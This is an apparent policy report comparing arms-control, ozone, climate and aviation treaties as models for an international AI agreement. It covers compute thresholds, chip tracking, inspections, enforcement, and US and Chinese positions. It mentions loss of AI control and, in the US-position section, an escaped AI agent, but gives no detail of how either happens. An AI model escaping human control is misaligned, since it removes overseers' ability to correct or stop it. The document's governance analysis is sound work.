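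Training a frontier AI model is like running a chemical plant, since it takes a large site and a lot of equipment. A published model is more like a germ, because one hidden copy is enough to make any number of others. The industry's attitude also matters. Chemical companies helped design inspections and tried them out in their own plants, while many drug companies resisted inspection. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards, which suggests they might help design inspections, but neither has yet had to accept a foreign inspector.

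The chemical treaty also covers new chemicals, because it bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a forbidden purpose, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists. The lists only determine which chemicals inspectors routinely check. An AI treaty could similarly ban a purpose, such as using AI to develop biological weapons, and keep a separate list of models for inspection. However, a ban on purposes would do little to prevent loss of control of AI, because nobody intends it.

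*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the best precedents for enforceable AI commitments. They are the best precedents for inspection, but North Korea and Syria suggest they are much weaker precedents for enforcement, at least against a state willing to accept isolation or one with the support of a permanent member of the Security Council.

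### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. It is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Every UN member has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

Trade rules gave countries a strong reason to join. From 1990, members had to refuse imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped importing some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose more customers as more countries joined. Poorer members got ten extra years to make the cuts and a fund to help pay for them.

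The treaty can also change quickly. Two-thirds of its members can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the decision binds all members without new ratification. This would be very useful for AI, because members of an AI treaty could lower its compute threshold as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. A government that expected to be outvoted might refuse to join, though, so the United States or China would probably insist on a veto of some kind.

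*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success to scientific consensus on the danger, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. It points out that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of organisation and gives countries more immediate reasons to compete. Only the financial help would be easy to copy. Manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, but a company that gave up its most capable model would have nothing equally good to sell. Scientists can also measure ozone-damaging gases in the air, whereas a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists used such measurements to show that someone was again producing a banned gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

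### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on volunteer scientists to assess what others have published, and does no research of its own. One of its recent reports had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on about 14,000 papers.

Governments have to approve the short summary of each report line by line, at a meeting where the authors can reject any change that contradicts the full report. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence afterwards if the same government approved it, but the process also lets governments remove things they dislike. In April 2014 several governments insisted on cutting figures that showed emissions by groups of countries, because they feared the figures would count against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the longer report, which fewer people read.

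The IPCC's line-by-line approval would suit AI poorly. Each full set of IPCC reports takes five to eight years, during which a developer may release a dozen models. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI is a better design for a fast-moving subject because it reports every year and does not need governments to approve its text, although governments may find its conclusions easier to ignore.

Huw Roberts, a critic cited by the Institute for Law & AI, adds that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC. Climate scientists also had public data, while much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to companies. An AI panel should therefore expect to report disagreement more often than consensus. It could still be useful if it said clearly what evidence would settle each dispute and who has that evidence.

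### The aviation auditor

In September 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt invited other governments to plan for air travel after the war. Representatives of 52 governments met in Chicago and agreed on a treaty by 7 December. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards.

ICAO checks whether each country has the laws, inspectors and procedures to certify aircraft and airlines, but does not certify them itself. If it finds a serious weakness, it tells the other members and offers help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, for instance, it organised training by experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States.

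Other governments can penalize a country whose aviation regulator falls short of ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet them. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not, so Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, by which time Mexico had changed its aviation law. The restriction did not need a vote by an international body, so no country could veto it.

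According to figures in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better engines, radar and training must explain much of that improvement, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made its audits compulsory only in 1999. Audits can also miss a failure by a respected regulator. Countries around the world relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

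### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would treat countries much as ICAO does. This is jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies a country's system of regulation, not its companies or models. It would work in five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. A small group could start and let others join later.
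2. Each government puts the standards into law and gives a regulator the power and staff to apply them.
3. The organisation audits each country. It checks both that the law exists and that the regulator can reliably enforce it.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that use AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them the specialised chips that AI needs.
5. If a country's standards slip, it loses its certificate and its access to those markets until it fixes the problem.

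The proposal would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each government would like others to bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. The arrangement could also collapse quickly if a country with a very large market left, because others might decide that they could not afford to stop trading with it.

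Jurisdictional certification would protect developers' secrets better than an IAEA for AI. American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, so no foreigner would need to see a developer's methods. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. However, this system would provide weaker proof of compliance. A government that wanted its companies to win a race could write excellent rules and quietly fail to enforce them, and an auditor who never entered a laboratory might not notice.

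Trade restrictions work best against countries that depend on the trade more than the countries imposing the restrictions do. The FAA could put pressure on Mexico, but few governments could bear the economic loss from banning every product that uses American AI. The certificate would therefore put the least pressure on the United States, where several leading developers are based.

Customs officers would also struggle to find out whether a foreign model had helped to design a car or write its software. Governments can trace software in some products. In January 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department barred the sale of internet-connected cars containing certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with the 2027 models, and it requires manufacturers to declare that they comply. But that rule covers only a few systems in one kind of product. It would be more practical to start with the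 sale of AI models and services, and leave out goods that AI only helped to make.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as encouraging evidence that treaties linked to trade are more likely to work. The study found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims and that those about trade and finance were the main exception. An AI safety treaty that uses trade as a penalty is not quite the same as a treaty about trade. The proposal gets better support from the study's finding that enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to help.

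#### What would a US regulator need?

The United States would fail an audit today because no federal law requires developers to have frontier models tested. An auditor also could not properly assess the government's pre-release review, because its framework is secret.

The FRONTIER Act would bring the country closer, but whether it went far enough would depend on how strict the international standards were. Trager and colleagues sketch a version with three kinds of licence:

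- A licence for each large model, which requires the developer to give the regulator information before training. The FRONTIER Act does not make developers get approval to train or release a model. The authors' example threshold of 10²⁴ operations is also a hundred times lower than the bill's, though they expected the number to change as algorithms improved.
- A licence for each company that trains such models, which it could lose for poor security or past violations. The bill licenses evaluators, not developers.
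- A licence for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. The bill's main duties fall on developers.

According to the paper, countries could meet the standards in different ways, so the organisation might accept licensed evaluators and a strong emergency power in place of these licences. Congress could make acceptance more likely by requiring the regulator to publish its rules and share its enforcement record with foreign auditors. The regulator would also have to show that it could do the work. A vacant directorship, like the one at CAISI, would count against it, as would a president's power to dismiss its head for acting against a favoured company.

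Finally, the United States would have to restrict trade with uncertified countries and let outsiders judge its own system. It has accepted outside judgement before. ICAO audited the FAA in 2007, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has evaluated US financial rules several times. Better audit results don't necessarily mean that the rules work, however. The share of countries that complied with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody knows whether money laundering fell.

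### Combining the precedents

Belfield would also begin with national regulators, but he wants an international agency to monitor companies and data centres as well as governments. He expects it to grow in stages, as the IAEA did. National safety institutes would first test models and compare results, then agree on common standards, and only later try remote monitoring and inspections. A country that refused would lose access to the most advanced chips. Certification could be an early stage of the same plan, since an auditor who had confirmed that a country's regulator was competent could work with that regulator when inspections began.

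*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) is a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual meeting started by the Chinese government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of Trager's co-authors. The report draws on the nuclear, climate and aviation bodies, the World Health Organization's system for reporting outbreaks, and the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. It concludes that none of these can simply be copied, because AI crosses more fields and its risks are harder to define, and it proposes a new system with the UN at the centre.

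The Chinese-led report and Belfield's plan differ on how to get countries to join. Belfield relies on controlling access to chips. The World Internet Conference objects to export controls and "technological blockades", which it says make countries less willing to cooperate. History partly supports both positions. The threat of losing trade helped persuade countries to join the ozone treaty, but its members imposed the same trade rules on every outsider and paid poorer countries to adapt. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it was meant to keep the United States ahead. Chip controls would look more like the ozone treaty's trade rules if any country, including a competitor of the United States, could get the chips by meeting published standards.

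Some of the World Internet Conference's proposals do not depend on settling that argument. The conference asks for a network to share information about new abilities and safety incidents, regular joint tests of frontier models, and agreements between the major economies to accept one another's test results. Governments could start sharing incident reports under a short treaty like the one they wrote after Chernobyl. Accepting one another's test results would take longer, because each government would first need a way to know that the tests were honest.

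## How could an international agreement be checked and enforced?

Most detailed proposals for an international AI agreement would control AI chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. Inspectors could probably account for new chips and monitor large data centres that their owners have declared. Small secret sites would be much harder to find, and no international body could easily punish the United States or China for having one.

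### A draft that would halt frontier training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft, with fifteen articles and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The agreement would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

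The rules for a training run depend on how many operations it uses:

- Below 10²² operations, nobody needs permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the government must report the run in advance and let inspectors see the code and data. The developer may use only approved methods, and needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, the draft bans the run.
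- For post-training, which means further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³.

The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is very strict. It would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The FRONTIER Act's duties begin at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher, and the bill would not forbid training even above that level. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Under the draft, a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

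The draft also requires every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them.

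Further rules cover research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to only monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them.

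### What a compute threshold allows

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, which gives:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations

The data centre would just exceed the draft's limit. The total is proportional to both the number of chips and the time they run, so 10,000 chips would do the same work in three days, and 1,000 chips would do ten times as much in 300 days.

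| Chips | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 × 10²² | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 289 days |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and calculate that 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ in two years instead of five. On either assumption, the largest cluster they would allow to go undeclared could do a small training run, but using it for a banned one would be impractical.

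The last column matters because proposals disagree widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors would have years to find a hidden site with 10,000 chips before it broke the highest limit, but only three days before it broke the lowest. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it would let developers build most of what worries MIRI.

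### What inspectors could observe

New chips are the easiest thing to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow each one to a declared data centre. The draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

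Finding all the chips that companies have already bought would be harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres, though it looked only for large sites. Sales records could probably identify many of the remaining owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might stay unaccounted for.

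Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, because such a site uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs a conspicuous cooling plant. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in the sample. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because only a few hundred to perhaps 1,300 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as thresholds fall. They note that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

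A site with 1,000 chips could break the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in a month, and satellites might well miss the site. To enforce the limit, governments would therefore need sales records, inspections and people willing to talk, such as the technicians who installed the chips.

Inspectors can check more inside a declared data centre. They can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. They can also ask the operator what a job was and rerun part of it to see whether the result matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Such a record would help two countries that did not trust each other's chips, but it would provide no information about an undeclared site.

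Research leaves fewer physical traces than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying a ban. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at exposing secret projects, and automated code review to be best for companies that have declared themselves. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so authorities could interview many of them. The 2025 draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An unexplained improvement in a country's models would be another reason to investigate.

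Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But researchers usually have to test an idea on a larger scale before they can rely on it, and larger tests are easier to notice. If AI systems come to do most of the research, though, a secret project will need few people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers.

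### Which tools already exist

Many proposals present untested ideas alongside working inspection methods as if both were ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the engineering literature and rates 20 tools by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and secret work by governments or chipmakers may be further along. The table gives examples.

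| Readiness | Ways to monitor and check | Ways to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use, inspections in person | Export controls, refusal of service by cloud companies |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | A register of chips, software that checks a chip's location | Wider controls on chipmaking supplies |
| No working prototype | Secure counters on chips, mathematical proof of what a training run did | Off-switches built into chips |
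| Idea only | A lock that opens only when several governments approve a training run | Built-in limits on how many chips can work together |

The location check is one tool that could be ready soon. A trusted computer sends a coded question to a chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

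Counting a chip's operations securely is further off. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. It might be enough for a secure counter to leave evidence of tampering that inspectors could find later, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do, even if it could not prevent tampering.

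Ansari cites an estimate that tools of this kind would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If work began in January 2027, they would become common between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. The tools a treaty needs most could therefore arrive too late, because governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari thinks that period could end as early as 2032 or as late as 2036.

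An agreement signed in the next few years would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements. The 2025 draft takes this into account by requiring owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. This would be effective but very expensive, because a company that had done nothing wrong could lose the use of a data centre due to a weakness in the inspectors' methods.

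### What happens as training becomes more efficient?

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer can do with 10²⁴ operations what once took 9 × 10²⁴. A fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow a model that once needed three times as much computing as DeepSeek-V3.

Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that estimates a factor of two to six per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about three, based on the falling price of using models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, but its author would not be surprised by anything from two to fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only how quickly developers match an ability that some model already has,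 and gets figures between 16 and 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | What 10²⁴ operations could match after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²⁶ |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, a computing limit that now allows only fairly modest models would, in two years, allow models equivalent to those at the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The technical body could lower the limit, but it would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Even if efficiency only triples each year, the draft's limit of 16 chips for undeclared clusters would have to fall to about two within two years to give the same protection. Inspectors would then be looking for equipment that a small business or even an enthusiast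 might own.

Progress might slow once an agreement was in force. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. If so, part of the measured progress came from the growth in computing, and a cap on computing would reduce that part. But Epoch AI warns that this result relies on extrapolating from much smaller experiments. Epoch AI also attributes much of recent progress to better training data, which developers can improve without larger training runs.

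*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the effective computing available for AI grows about 11-fold each year, with cheaper hardware multiplying it by 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Chip controls could stop the growth from hardware and spending, but effective computing would still triple every year, which is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips. A ban on the relevant research could reduce that remaining growth, but it is the part of the draft that inspectors would find hardest to check.

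Some progress hardly shows up in a count of training operations. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the large model's performance with 3% of the computing. A model can also do better with more time to work on each answer, and a limit on training does not count the operations used to produce answers. The 2025 draft partly deals with this by setting a lower limit for post-training and letting the technical body test whether models trained below the ban are becoming more capable. Any agreement with a compute threshold would need similar tests to determine when to lower it.

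A threshold seems able to slow AI development for a few years, but it would be a poor permanent barrier. The delay may still be useful if governments use it to develop better safeguards.

### Secret sites, spying and existing models

To detect data centres that a government has hidden, the draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. On a council of two, the equivalent rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both members objected.

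Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, and the draft forbids each country from interfering with the other's satellites and similar methods of observation. Intelligence gathering would help with large sites, and a refusal to allow an inspection would itself be a warning sign, but there would still be a lot of doubt about small sites.

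Inspection could also become a cover for spying, and the country that was ahead would have more to lose. The draft therefore requires inspectors to examine code and data on site or through a secure system, and forbids them to take data away. For short-notice inspections, the inspected country must also approve the team's members. Scher suggests that software could review the code and report only whether the code broke a rule, although both sides would first have to trust the software. These measures would reduce the risk of spying, but Ansari is right that a system cannot offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

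Researchers as well as companies would be under surveillance. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. That reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. An agreement could start with the least intrusive methods, such as protected channels for whistleblowers, before requiring anything like monitoring software on researchers' computers.

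Military data centres are harder to check. Exempting them completely would leave a large gap, since a government could move forbidden work to a military site. The draft does not exempt them, but it lets sensitive sites have fewer visits from foreigners and more automatic checks. Most of the automatic checks that might satisfy a rival have no working prototype. For now, measuring power and network traffic from outside the building could give some evidence of a large training run but could not rule one out, so governments would have to let inspectors in or accept the uncertainty.

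No agreement can recall the open models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and many of them were open. The draft would let people keep using these open models and ban only large modifications to them. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much in building superintelligence.

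Amodei says that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, which weakens that assumption. If existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors would need to monitor what people use them for as well as what they train. That would be much more intrusive, and nobody could fully monitor an open model running on a privately owned computer. According to the draft, delay would make its plan harder to carry out.

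### What could be done about a violation?

Under the draft, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is not good enough, the available measures become more severe:

| Measure | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring or loss of chips | The Executive Council, by consensus | The United States or China could block action against itself |
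| Trade restrictions and sanctions | Each government | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Binding UN sanctions | The Security Council | Five countries have a veto |
| Sabotage or military force | Any member, as a last resort | It could start a war |

Losing access to new chips is probably the best early penalty for most countries. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, and members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. But a country could keep using the chips it already had. The penalty would also affect the United States much less, because Nvidia and other leading chip designers are based there. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to respond with other trade measures, such as the limits it put on rare-earth metal exports during the 2025 trade dispute.

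The draft lists an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps that should normally come before force, but it doesn't solve the problem of the veto. The appeal could therefore work only against a country that no permanent member wanted to protect.

Each of the two leading countries would comply mainly out of fear that the other would go back to racing if it cheated. As in the two-state race described earlier, that fear deters cheating only if detection is likely and neither country expects a short lead to be decisive. Spending on better detection would therefore probably do more for enforcement than adding more penalties.

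The draft's article on force would let a member sabotage, seize or destroy another country's AI hardware, even if that country had never signed the treaty. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. They base the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject the idea that it allows force against a more distant threat. Under Article 103, the Charter takes priority over other treaties, so signing this one would not make such an attack lawful.

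The evidence would be weakest for small hidden sites, so a frightened government might attack another country because of a mistake, possibly one with nuclear weapons. An agreement limited to reporting incidents and testing models would not need an article on force, because a single violation would be much less serious.

A member could withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, under supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and has no comparable rule about giving up equipment. But a government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. It could expel the inspectors instead, and with 100,000 chips it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a month.

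The number of chips a country has when it leaves the agreement therefore matters more than the length of notice it must give. The draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a large stock. Other possible measures are switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, and moving important data centres to third countries. Inspectors could check a production limit with existing methods because there are few chip factories, but the switches would take years to develop.

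## Would the United States, China and other countries join?

The US government rejects any international body with authority over AI. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, but it has set up its own AI organisation in Shanghai and has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. A treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues drafted therefore has no support from the two governments it depends on most. But the two governments have begun to talk to each other about AI incidents.

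### What the United States has said

In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Washington considered the UN the wrong venue and wanted countries to keep control of their own AI policies. The UN launched the Global Dialogue the day after Kratsios spoke, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

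Kratsios gave another reason at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said AI could not improve people's lives if it was subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. The administration wants other countries to adopt American technology instead, which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "real AI sovereignty".

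The accidents of summer 2026 did not change this position. In September Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (ABC News), and he opposed any new global structure to constrain it. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation). Trump told the General Assembly that week, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times).

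These are reasonable objections to a UN office that approves models, but they hardly apply to a system for warning other governments about an escaped AI agent. The administration seems to accept this distinction. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said there were "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, and that the government was talking with its allies about joint responses to certain security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

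The United States also has an interest in avoiding a global limit, though its officials did not mention this in these speeches. American companies lead the industry and would lose the most from a limit, while most of the votes for it would come from countries with no frontier developer.

### What China has said

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He criticised "digital hegemony" and countries that form cliques and make others take sides. His complaint fits US export controls on chips and US pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology, though he did not name the United States.

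Fu also asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech. He wanted humans to keep the final decision in military uses of AI, and developing countries to have more say in governing it. The report mentions no offer to limit training or accept inspections. Fu repeated the main points at another Council debate on 24 November, where he warned governments against "overstretching the concept of national security" (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)).

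The fullest statement of China's policy is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. The non-binding plan has thirteen points, including testing AI for risks and sharing information about threats. Its principles include development, safety and controllability, respect for sovereignty, and open cooperation.

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen documents and institutions to compare Chinese policy with that of other AI bodies. Each score adds up the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety. China's two initiatives scored +1.5 and +2, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and the European Union's AI Act −2. The scores rest on the researchers' own reading, and four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in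 Beijing. Because of the subtraction, a document that stressed every subject could score nearly the same as one that stressed none. The scores are still a fair guide to what China talks about most, but they don't measure how strict a safety agreement it would accept.

China would have reason to sign an agreement on the pace of AI development, because it is behind in advanced chips and a limit that also held back American companies might help it. But China's emphasis on sovereignty would make intrusive inspections hard to accept, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it was in a similar position.

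### China's new organisation

Li Qiang also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, with Guterres present, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Iran and Serbia, but not India or any member of the G7. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), WAICO had 38 members by November, about a fifth as many as the UN.

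The WAICO agreement takes effect, and the organization can legally begin work, once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first.

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with others that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and supporting open-source development. Its functions do not include inspecting laboratories or punishing members. Any state can apply to join, but WAICO's Council, in which every member has a seat, must approve the application. Members can leave with a year's notice.

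The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, it decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those could make a decision. If only three countries had ratified, two could decide for the whole organisation. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then hardly be an international organisation.

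WAICO's member states will pay dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. Companies and individuals can also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund a body that writes standards for AI, so WAICO will need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). But its agreement commits it to promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, and SESEC lists support for the UN as one of WAICO's three priorities. Magliveras thinks the UN could find it hard to leave WAICO out of its discussions if WAICO produced real rules. That would give China more influence at the UN but no power over American developers. China is the only member with leading frontier developers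 of its own, so for now WAICO looks much more like a development organisation than an inspectorate.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a US-Chinese summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that meeting, and *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comments on it.

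| Point | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US government, September | Official announcement |
| AI "always under human control" | China, November | China's account of the talks |
| Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump, November | A remark, with no details |
| Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent, November | A remark; no written statement from the talks included it |

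Bessent's account is plausible because Fu had publicly asked for much the same thing in September. But without a written text, nobody can tell what the two sides promised. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice is involved in the decision, but this may not be the kind of involvement Xi or Trump meant.

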